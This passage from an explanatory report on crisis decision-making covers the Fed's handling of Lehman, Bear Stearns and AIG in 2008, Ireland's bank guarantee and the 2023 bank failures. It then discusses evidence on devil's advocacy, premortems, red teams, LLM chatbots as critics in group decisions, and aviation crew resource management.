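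Much of this borrowing was through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. The securities are collateral, which the lender can keep if the bank does not repay. To be safe, lenders lend less cash than the securities are worth, perhaps $95 for every $100.

In a run, lenders lose confidence in a bank and each tries to get out before the others. Suppose that on a Friday a bank has assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion, and has to repay $40 billion on Monday. If nobody will lend to it and buyers want a 20% discount, it must sell assets worth $50 billion to raise the cash. It loses $10 billion on the sale, and after the repayment it has assets of $50 billion and debts of $55 billion. A bank that was only short of cash (illiquid) on Friday now owes more than it owns (insolvent).

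A central bank can stop a run on a firm by lending it cash. America's central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), normally lends only to deposit-taking banks. But section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to other firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. The Fed used this power for Bear Stearns in March 2008 and for the insurer American International Group (AIG) in September, but not to save Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt the day before AIG's rescue.

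| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Sunday evening, 16 March | Sunday evening, 14 September | Tuesday 16 September, as its cash ran out |
| Options | A sale with Fed support, or bankruptcy | A sale, with other banks financing the bad assets; a slow liquidation at the banks' expense; bankruptcy | A loan from private banks, a loan from the Fed, or bankruptcy |
| Information | A hurried look at the bank's books | Six months of monitoring, but little detail on derivatives | A warning four days earlier that cash might last 5 to 10 days |
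| Main participants | Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke, New York Fed president Timothy Geithner, JPMorgan and Bear Stearns | Paulson, Geithner, Christopher Cox of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the heads of the big banks, with Bernanke in Washington | Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner, the Fed's board and AIG |
| Result | JPMorgan bought it, and the Fed lent $29 billion | Bankruptcy, with $639 billion of assets | The Fed lent up to $85 billion and the government took a stake of almost 80% |

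### Six months to prepare

Bear Stearns collapsed within a week. Its repo lenders had been demanding more collateral since the previous autumn, and in March they withdrew, as did its hedge-fund customers and trading partners, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis. The Fed lent $29 billion to finance assets valued at $30 billion, and JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of any losses. The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which let investment banks borrow overnight against securities.

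Officials expected Lehman to be next. The FCIC's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) quotes their emails. A stress test in June suggested that Lehman could lose $66 billion in a run and had only $51 billion to meet it. In July a New York Fed official wrote that the crucial question would be whether the firm was likely to find a buyer, because otherwise the government might be stuck with the loan. A colleague, William Dudley, proposed moving $60 billion of Lehman's assets into a separate company, with a $55 billion loan from the Fed, but the plan was never carried out.

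Lehman had more than a million derivative contracts, and the officials also knew they could not tell who would owe what to whom if it failed. But asking Lehman for that information might start the run they feared. When New York Fed officials met Lehman in August to request data, the meeting caused a stir, and they had to assure the firm that they were not singling it out. They were also very reluctant to ask for copies of the main contracts, as the FCIC reports in *September 2008*, because the request would send a "huge negative signal." On 5 September, ten days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, they were still planning to write the "playbook" for a failing investment bank that Paulson had been asking for.

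A rule requiring every investment bank to report its contracts each month would have avoided this problem, because routine reporting would not have singled out any one firm. By August it was too late to introduce such a rule without attracting attention.

### "Not one penny"

On 9 September, Lehman's talks with a Korean investor collapsed, and its shares fell 45%. Lenders cut their exposure to Lehman, and the clearing banks that handled its payments demanded more collateral. In stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, a consultant who worked on the official examination of the bankruptcy blames those demands, chiefly JPMorgan's, for the timing of the failure.

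On 10 September, the New York Fed drafted a plan for the weekend. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court, reconstructs it. The Fed would summon the heads of the big banks with at most two hours' notice, to prevent leaks. Paulson would tell them that they had until Asian markets opened to find a solution and that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. Officials would decide in advance how much the Fed might lend, but not tell the bankers. They hoped to repeat their success of 1998, when 14 firms put $3.6 billion into a failing hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management.

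On Friday evening Paulson told the bankers that "not one penny" would come from the government. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, later confirmed to Valukas that the public refusal was a bargaining strategy. The strategy partly worked. Bank of America withdrew when Paulson would not take about $65 billion of assets off Lehman's books. But Barclays, a British bank, was willing to buy most of the firm, and by Sunday morning the other banks had agreed to finance assets that Barclays did not want.

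The deal failed over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to stand behind Lehman's trades until the sale was complete, as JPMorgan had for Bear Stearns. British law required a shareholder vote for that, and the vote would take a month or two. Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority, said it first heard of the guarantee on Saturday night. Baxter said that Barclays had known about the guarantee all along, but that the New York Fed did not learn it was a problem until late on Sunday. Geithner had spoken to the British regulator on Thursday. If he had listed the Fed's conditions then, both sides would have had two more days to look for a way round the vote.

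They might still have failed. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, admitted two years later that he had vetoed the purchase because he did not want British taxpayers to stand behind an American bank. He had also wondered why no American bank wanted the deal if it was so good.

The bargaining strategy may have made this worse. On Friday, Paulson had told Darling that the New York Fed might help Barclays if necessary, while telling the bankers and the press that there would be no help for anyone. The public refusal also made a change of course embarrassing. "No way in hell Paulson could blink now," his chief of staff wrote on Sunday morning. Weick's warning about public commitments applies here, because Paulson now had to defend a refusal that had begun as a tactic.

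That afternoon Baxter told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy. Valukas found that the New York Fed did not know Lehman's London arm got all its cash from the parent company in New York. Despite six months of monitoring, Fed officials were surprised when the bankruptcy pushed the London arm into administration.

### The other company in the building

On Friday night Vikram Pandit, the head of Citigroup, asked whether the group would also discuss AIG. "Let's focus on Lehman," Geithner replied. That same day, AIG's executives had warned New York Fed officials that a lower credit rating would cost the company about $13 billion in cash, and that 12 large firms were on the other side of $1 trillion of its derivatives.

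The value of saving Lehman depended partly on what happened to AIG, though concentrating on one firm was understandable with two days left. Paulson later wrote that the bankers had reason to ask why they should weaken themselves for Lehman if another firm would need help right afterwards. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on Monday, an attempt to arrange a private loan failed, and on Tuesday the Fed lent AIG the money.

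### Did the law forbid a rescue?

Bernanke has said since October 2008 that the Fed could not legally save Lehman because the firm lacked enough collateral for the loan it needed. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), the economist Laurence Ball argues that this claim is false and was not why the Fed decided against a rescue.

The records support his first point. *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018) found almost no discussion of legal authority or the adequacy of collateral before the bankruptcy. The New York Fed's plan of 10 September listed unresolved legal issues, but Valukas notes that the power to lend was not among them. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He later said he regretted not being more straightforward. The FCIC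 concluded that officials used the legal argument to justify their decision after the fact.

The three officials' explanations also differ. Paulson told Valukas that the government had no authority to inject capital, which is different from lending. He accepted that the Fed might be able to lend against any collateral, but feared that a loan would make Lehman's clients flee. Geithner stressed that there was no buyer, and warned Bernanke that the Fed would be "lending into a run". These may have been good reasons to think a loan would fail, but they do not show that it would have been illegal.

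Politics probably mattered too. Paulson said he could not be "Mr. Bailout", and his chief of staff worried about the press. Baxter denied that officials sacrificed Lehman to teach other firms a lesson. Ball thinks Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although the law gave the Fed that authority.

### Was there enough collateral?

Lehman reported assets worth $28 billion more than its debts. Other banks thought it had overvalued its property and similar investments by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put the true figure between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Nobody could say with confidence whether the firm was solvent, but section 13(3) did not require it to be.

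Ball then considers the worst possible run. Lehman owed about $570 billion, of which $115 billion was long-term debt not due for at least a year. If every other creditor demanded cash at once, Lehman would need to borrow $455 billion from the Fed. Repaying those creditors would free all its assets, worth about $570 billion, to serve as collateral for the loan. The Fed would lose money only if those assets turned out to be worth at least a fifth less.

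Ball's more realistic estimate is that Lehman needed $88 billion to survive for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion of securities that the Fed's facility accepted. On those figures, the collateral could have lost almost a third of its value before the Fed lost anything. But the estimate is speculative, as Ball says, and he made it years later with documents that nobody had assembled that Sunday. Valukas reports that a trial run by Lehman on Monday morning identified at least $72 billion of eligible securities. That is less than $88 billion, but it is a minimum and may not cover everything the group owned.

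The Fed has never published a rival calculation. The FCIC asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was in dollars, and he did not give a figure. On the Sunday afternoon before Lehman's bankruptcy, he was still emailing a colleague to ask how much capital Lehman would have needed, in case someone asked him.

The meaning of "satisfaction" is also in dispute. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, told the FCIC that the Fed had to be "pretty confident" of repayment, but he had also concluded that insisting on full security would defeat the purpose of the law. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* quotes the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, who calls the supposed barrier "pure spin". Philip Wallach disagrees with him and thinks such a loose reading would let the Fed spend public money like a government. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*,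 two economists doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm, and that a rescue would have limited the crisis.

The evidence doesn't settle whether saving Lehman would have prevented the panic. John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch, called the bankruptcy the biggest mistake of the crisis. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan thought that panic would have come anyway, because AIG's problems had nothing to do with Lehman. Nobody seems to have worked out what a loan of a few weeks would require, and that is a fairer criticism than condemning the decision for what followed, which is outcome bias. Such a loan might have carried Lehman to the Barclays vote or allowed a slower closure, much as Clay's airlift gave Truman a month. The Fed did lend Lehman's New York brokerage $20 billion to $28 billion a night for three days after the bankruptcy, until Barclays took over most of the lending.

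### Ireland's overnight guarantee

Two weeks later, Irish ministers went to the other extreme. On Monday 29 September, shares in Anglo Irish Bank fell by almost half, and the bank had almost run out of cash. The prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, met officials and regulators late into the night, and the heads of the two largest banks came to ask for action. By morning the government had guaranteed most of the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual output.

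The government's advisers at Merrill Lynch had set out several options and warned that a broad guarantee could exceed €500 billion and damage the state's credit rating. They also described the banks as profitable and well capitalized, apart from their shortage of cash. If they had been right about the banks, the guarantee might have cost almost nothing. But the banks had made enormous property loans that borrowers could not repay, and the state eventually put about €64 billion into them. The guarantee did not cause all of that spending, since any government would probably have protected depositors.

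Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, concluded in his 2010 official report that some extensive guarantee was hard to avoid. He criticized the decision to include existing long-term bonds and some subordinated debt, whose owners earn more interest because they are supposed to take losses before other creditors. Those investors could not have withdrawn their money that week, so protecting them did little to stop the run. Ministers could have guaranteed deposits and new borrowing that night and postponed a decision on the rest until someone had examined the banks' loans.

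### Did preparation help in 2023?

After 2008, regulators made large banks write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could close the banks without causing a panic. Such plans were tested over two weekends in March 2023.

Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on Thursday 9 March, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on Friday morning. The bank had submitted its first resolution plan only three months earlier, and no acceptable buyer appeared that weekend. On Sunday evening officials used an existing emergency exception to protect all depositors, including those above the insurance limit. The Fed's review found that in 2022 the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Fed, and that it had not arranged enough collateral in advance. The bank could have fixed much of this problem, a smaller version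 of Lehman's, before the run began.

Credit Suisse had a far more developed plan, and the Swiss authorities were ready to use it on the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023, but they arranged a sale to UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs instead. That October, a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, judged the plan a workable alternative but found unresolved legal problems with imposing losses on bondholders abroad. The plan gave the authorities a second option when they negotiated, which Paulson did not have, but they did not trust it enough to choose it.

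The Swiss also needed powers that their plan had not secured. The government issued emergency rules to provide more public lending and to let the sale go ahead without shareholder votes, the kind of obstacle that had stopped Barclays. The regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds as part of the rescue. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had no sufficient legal basis, and the regulator said it would appeal. A cabinet that creates such powers on a Sunday, without the months of debate a parliament could have held before the crisis, may have to defend them for years.

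## Do devil's advocates, red teams and premortems improve decisions?

Ireland's overnight guarantee depended on the belief that the banks were sound and only short of cash. Ministers might have promised less if someone at the meeting had been assigned to attack that belief. Several methods give people this job. In devil's advocacy, one or two members attack the favoured plan. In dialectical inquiry, two groups debate rival plans built on opposite assumptions. In a premortem, everyone assumes that the plan has failed and explains why. A red team is a separate group that challenges the plan or plays the adversary.

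### How to run each method

Suppose an aviation regulator has to decide what to do about a type of airliner after a crash. Most of its officials think a badly maintained part was to blame. They want to keep the planes flying and inspect them over the next month.

In devil's advocacy, the officials write the plan and its assumptions on one page. One or two critics separately look for errors and missing evidence and write down their objections. The officials answer the objections, change the plan or drop it, and the critics reply once more. A small group can do this in two or three hours, most of which the critics spend preparing.

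Dialectical inquiry also needs a rival plan, which Richard Cosier considered its basic difference from devil's advocacy. A second group reverses the officials' assumptions, supposing for example that the fault is in the flight software, so every plane of this type has it and inspecting parts will not find it. The group writes a plan for that case, probably to ground the fleet. Writing a serious rival plan takes at least a day. The two groups then debate, list the assumptions that survive, and build a final plan on those.

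The premortem is the quickest to learn. Klein (2003), in *The Pre‐Mortem*, allows about an hour for it.

1. Everyone reads the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed completely, without saying why.
3. Each person spends about three minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure.
4. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until nobody has any left.
5. The group picks the most serious reasons and changes the plan to deal with them.

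The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* adds that the exercise needs a strong facilitator. In a crisis, the group should also run it on the main alternative, even if that is waiting. Otherwise the regulator's officials will have a long list of ways that flying could go wrong and no list of ways that grounding the planes could.

For a red team, the head of the regulator gives three or four outside engineers the same data, a precise question and a deadline. They write down their findings before they hear the officials' arguments, and they report directly to her. Outsiders have to learn the case first, so this usually takes several days. (Klein's hour comes from his instructions. The other times are rough estimates.)

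### Is a debate better than consensus?

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and ordinary consensus in groups that had to recommend a business strategy. Both debate methods led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept their group's decision.

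In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) looked for the reason in new data. Groups that debated did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. That average is a low standard, since picking one member at random would match it on average and take much less time.

It is less clear which kind of debate is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy developed better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies in the best long-term position. It also satisfied participants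 most, unlike in earlier experiments. These results are mixed, so the time available is probably a better basis for choosing between the two methods.

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary. This suggests that reading a good critique is useful, but someone reading alone does not have to argue with colleagues or lose face by changing sides. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies.

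The loss of acceptance can cancel out the gain in quality. Suppose a debate raises the chance of choosing the right plan from 60% to 70%, but leaves people resentful, so that they carry out the plan properly 80% of the time instead of 95%. The overall chance of success then falls from 57% to 56%. This matters most when the people who argued also have to carry out the decision, and less when a leader takes advice from one group and gives orders to another.

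### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks it matters a great deal whether a dissenter believes what he argues. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case. The participant saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these people agreed with her that the sum should be low. In some versions, a third wanted a high sum and was presented either as believing in it or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. His arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

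Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. They measured the number and quality of people's solutions, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even a critic who believes the objections therefore seems to be less effective when presenting them as a role.

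These results are compatible with the business experiments, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and still worse than someone who sincerely disagrees. Schweiger and his colleagues compared devil's advocacy with consensus and looked at groups' final recommendations, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent and looked at the ideas individuals came up with.

In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in a study of 201 employees and managers. They measured how strongly groups preferred to read information that supported their favourite option. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than adding a devil's advocate did.

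One reason may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence. Suppose 20% of plans are bad, and an honest adviser objects to 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. When she objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 20% to 60%. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection leaves that chance at 20%, and only his arguments can help the group. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth gives another reason, that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

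Groups can also use the label "devil's advocate" to avoid taking a sincere critic seriously. George Ball opposed escalation in Vietnam because he thought it would fail. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, wrote that colleagues encouraged Ball to become their in-house devil's advocate. They could then listen to him politely, feel that they had heard the other side, and carry on.

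A leader should therefore first ask privately who has doubts, then invite one of those people to present her doubts as her own. If she is junior and afraid of the consequences, calling her a devil's advocate gives her some protection but will probably make her objections carry less weight.

### Where the premortem's 30% comes from

Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Consultants have repeated the figure since.

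Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events and compared the number and type of reasons they gave. People gave more reasons when they were told that the outcome was certain, and certainty mattered more than whether the event was in the past or the future. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct, so the study does not show that premortems improve decisions. If a group lists thirteen reasons for failure instead of ten, the extra three help only if at least one is a real danger that the group would otherwise have missed and can do something about.

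In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) came closer to testing the method by having 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other ways of reviewing it, such as listing its pros and cons. That is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. If their confidence was justified, the exercise might make them hesitate when they ought to act.

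Neither experiment tested whether plans that go through a premortem succeed more often. The main reasons to use the method are that it is easy to run and lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. The silent writing should also help with hidden profiles, as private lists of facts do.

### Who picks the red team?

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, as director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders study the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write rival estimates. The most famous panel, known as Team B, was led by the historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet intentions. It reasonably criticized the CIA for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But it also made serious errors. It projected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union turned out to have. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for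 detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist anyway.

The organizers had chosen members who were known to consider the Soviet threat more serious than the CIA did, so it was no surprise that their findings were more alarming. The findings soon leaked, and opponents of arms control used them to support their case. A second panel of people known to consider the threat less serious would have made it easier to see which conclusions came from the evidence and which came from the choice of members.

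The reviews before the 2011 raid in Abbottabad, Pakistan, addressed a much narrower question: whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in the town. CIA analysts suspected that he was, but nobody had identified him. Officials asked analysts who had not worked on the case to look for other explanations, and Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, arranged a last review shortly before the raid. Estimates that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. President Obama later said he had treated the odds as roughly even.

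That range mattered only if Obama would have decided differently at one end of it. If he thought a raid was worth the risk at anything above 30%, he didn't need to resolve the disagreement, but if he needed 70%, the decision depended on it. The reviewers were also working from largely the same evidence as the original analysts, so their agreement that no other explanation fitted better was less reassuring than new evidence, such as a photograph, would have been. Bin Laden's presence in the compound does not show that the 95% estimate was the best one.

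Broader tests of intelligence methods are not very encouraging. In the "analysis of competing hypotheses", an analyst lists rival explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on intelligence analysts in 2018. Analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than those who worked however they liked. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. Averaging takes minutes. It suits questions with a probability for an answer, such as whether bin Laden was in the compound, but it doesn't help people think of a new plan.

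Red teams can lose their influence when the people in charge overrule an unwelcome result. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the adversary and sank much of the American fleet at the start. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted his tactics, and he gave up his command in protest.

Disagreement can also become routine. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. Hamas's attack in October 2023 still surprised military intelligence, although Israeli press reports say that the unit's head had sent warnings in the preceding weeks. When a unit has to disagree every week, its objections become less informative, like those of a devil's advocate who objects to every plan. They might be more informative if the unit could also report that it had looked and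 found nothing wrong.

A red team can also come too late. After Paulson told the bankers that "not one penny" would come from the government, even an excellent critique of that position would have been hard to use.

### Can a language model play the critic?

Several researchers have tried using language models as devil's advocates, because a model can produce objections in seconds and faces no career risk for dissenting. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group also received a prediction from a separate AI system, which was often wrong. In some groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued against the majority's opinion, and in others it argued against the AI system's prediction. The chatbot either posted three objections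 at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

Of the four versions, only the chatbot that kept replying and attacked the AI system's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about six or seven percentage points if groups are right a little over half the time. The result was barely below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.047). With four versions tested, the chance of at least one such result would be up to 19% even if none worked. The chatbots that attacked the majority, as a devil's advocate traditionally does, made no clear difference.

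The groups that performed best rated their own performance lowest of all the groups and found their teammates' information less useful. Leaders who judge a method by how people felt afterwards might abandon one that works.

Two larger experiments gave groups hidden profiles to solve. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, studied 1,475 people in 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. A chatbot that guided the discussion got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the groups' choices.

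In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with a GPT-5-based chatbot, which they tested in 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate. The chatbot summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did not know which candidate was best. Of the 92 groups with the chatbot, 52 chose the right candidate (57%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (33%). It made no difference whether the chatbot wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

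It is impossible to tell how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because the chatbot did all three jobs. The scoring may also overstate the benefit, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the chatbot were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may come from winning over a third member when two were already right, which would matter little in a cabinet where the majority or the leader decides. The task was also easier than many hidden-profile tasks, because the members did not all favor the same wrong candidate at first.

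In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors. Every group did one task without AI and one with a chatbot. In half of the groups, the chatbot raised objections after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

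Juniors were more satisfied when the chatbot only raised its own objections. When it passed on the juniors' objections, they felt less safe than with no chatbot, scoring 3.17 out of 7 compared with 4.25. Several had watched the seniors ignore their ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. There were only twelve juniors in each version, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether decisions improved. About 80% of the decisions went the way the seniors preferred. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports greater satisfaction, but the matching figures suggest that it covers half of the same groups.

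A chatbot set up to object during meetings is an extreme case of insincere dissent. It is probably more useful beforehand. An official could ask it for twenty objections, discard the weak ones, and present the two that worry her as her own.

### An hour, a day or a week

A group with an hour should run a premortem on the plan and a shorter one on the option of waiting. The evidence that this improves results is limited, but premortems take little effort and anyone can take part. A group with only fifteen minutes should keep the silent writing and one round of reading aloud.

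If there is a day to decide, the leader should find someone who really doubts the plan and give that person a few hours, an assistant and access to the evidence. If nobody has doubts, an assigned devil's advocate is the next best choice. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers split into two groups that wrote and exchanged rival plans within a day, but they had already discussed the options for three days. A group that has only just heard about the problem will probably write one good plan and one that is easy to reject.

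A group with a week to decide has time for dialectical inquiry, while a small red team works separately on the most important factual question, such as whether a faulty part or the software caused a crash. The red team should report by about the fourth day, before the leader speaks publicly, and the leader should answer each of its main points in writing.

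## What has crew training in aviation changed?

Premortems and red teams take an hour or more, but a flight crew in trouble may have only a few minutes. Airlines therefore train crews to raise doubts, listen to one another and divide the work during an emergency. This training, called crew resource management (CRM), grew out of accidents in which someone in the cockpit suspected the danger but did not press the concern.

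### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria forced two Boeing 747s to divert to the neighbouring island of Tenerife. By the time they could leave, fog had reached the runway. The KLM captain started his take-off while the Pan Am plane was still taxiing on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people, according to Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979).

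*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), the official Spanish report, mainly blamed the KLM captain for taking off without clearance. His first officer had already stopped him once by pointing out that they had no clearance. As the plane gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was off the runway. The captain, one of KLM's most senior instructors, insisted that it was, and nobody in the cockpit asked again. Dutch investigators gave more weight to radio misunderstandings.

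On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 heard a thump as they lowered the landing gear near Portland, Oregon, and some of the lights that confirm the gear is down did not come on. The plane circled for an hour while they checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. Then it ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the plane began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for about an hour.

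At about 17.50, the captain said he wanted another fifteen minutes. The flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here", but he didn't say when the tanks would be empty, and went back to preparing figures for the landing. The first officer asked three times how much fuel they had. When he warned that they were losing an engine, the captain asked, "Why?" The first officer didn't tell the captain to get the plane on the ground until after an engine had stopped.

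The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to watch the fuel, and said the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the problem was or failed to get their concern across to him. Apparently nobody had the job of monitoring the fuel.

### From charm school to error management

After the Portland crash, the NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive. At a 1979 NASA workshop for airlines, researchers traced most of the human error in crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes what the airlines did next.

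United Airlines started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. It borrowed from management seminars and had pilots diagnose their own leadership styles. Many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as choosing supplies for survival on the moon, and some pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school". Later courses concentrated on briefings, stress and decisions in flight. In the 1990s airlines extended the training to cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics, and began to build it into technical training and checklists.

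Helmreich and his co-authors thought this expansion had obscured the purpose of CRM. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it taught people to work together better, and didn't mention preventing errors. The researchers proposed teaching it as error management, in which crews try to avoid errors, catch the ones they make before those take effect, and limit the damage from the rest. This requires people to admit mistakes, so the researchers also urged airlines not to punish honest ones. A confidential reporting programme at American Airlines received almost 6,000 reports in two years.

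### What crews practise

Before take-off, the captain gives a briefing on what could go wrong and who would do what. She might say that she will stop for an engine failure below a certain speed and continue above it, so that the crew don't have to debate the question at 150 miles an hour.

*Graded assertiveness* gives a junior person a series of increasingly firm ways to object. On Flight 173, the first officer might have begun by asking, "How long can we circle on this fuel?" If the captain had said there was plenty, he could have replied, "We have 5,000 pounds, and that lasts 23 minutes." If the captain had still wanted to wait, he could have said, "Captain, I'm not comfortable with this. We need to start the approach now." The last step is to take over, which crews reserve for immediate danger. The first officer actually asked the mildest kind of question three times and did not go further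 until it was too late.

In *closed-loop communication*, the person who receives a message repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. At Tenerife, the KLM first officer told the controller that they were "at take-off". The controller thought the plane was waiting, said "OK" and told it to stand by. Pan Am transmitted at the same moment, so the KLM crew heard the "OK" clearly but not what followed. Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only when giving or cancelling a take-off clearance, and otherwise say "departure".

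Crews also separate flying from problem solving. One pilot controls the plane and the other works on the fault, so that they don't both stare at a warning light while the plane loses height.

Many European airlines teach a sequence called FORDEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check) for decisions that allow a few minutes' thought. The crew of Flight 173 could have used it at 17.49 as follows.

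| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| Facts | Indicators on the wings show the main landing gear locked down. The gauges show 5,000 pounds of fuel, enough for about 23 minutes. The airport is within about 20 nautical miles. |
| Options | Start the approach now, or circle and land at about 18.05. |
| Risks and benefits | Landing now gives the cabin crew less time to prepare for an evacuation. Waiting leaves about 1,500 pounds at touchdown, less than seven minutes' worth, and the main gauge could be reading 1,200 pounds too high. |
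| Decision | Start the approach and finish preparing the cabin on the way. |
| Execution | The first officer flies, the engineer calls out the fuel every two minutes, and the captain deals with the cabin. |
| Check | At 17.55 the gauges should show about 3,700 pounds. If they show less, declare a fuel emergency. |

The steps are easy to fill in with hindsight, and a crew that leaves out a fact can complete them all and still choose badly. But the decisive calculation takes only a few seconds, and the transcript shows no sign that anyone did it aloud.

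### Why crews press on

At 17.38, the captain of Flight 173 had 7,000 pounds of fuel and a sensible plan to circle for another 15 or 20 minutes. He kept to it as the fuel ran down. Psychologists use the term plan continuation for the tendency to carry on with a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed. This is easy to do when conditions worsen gradually, because each minute looks little more dangerous than the one before.

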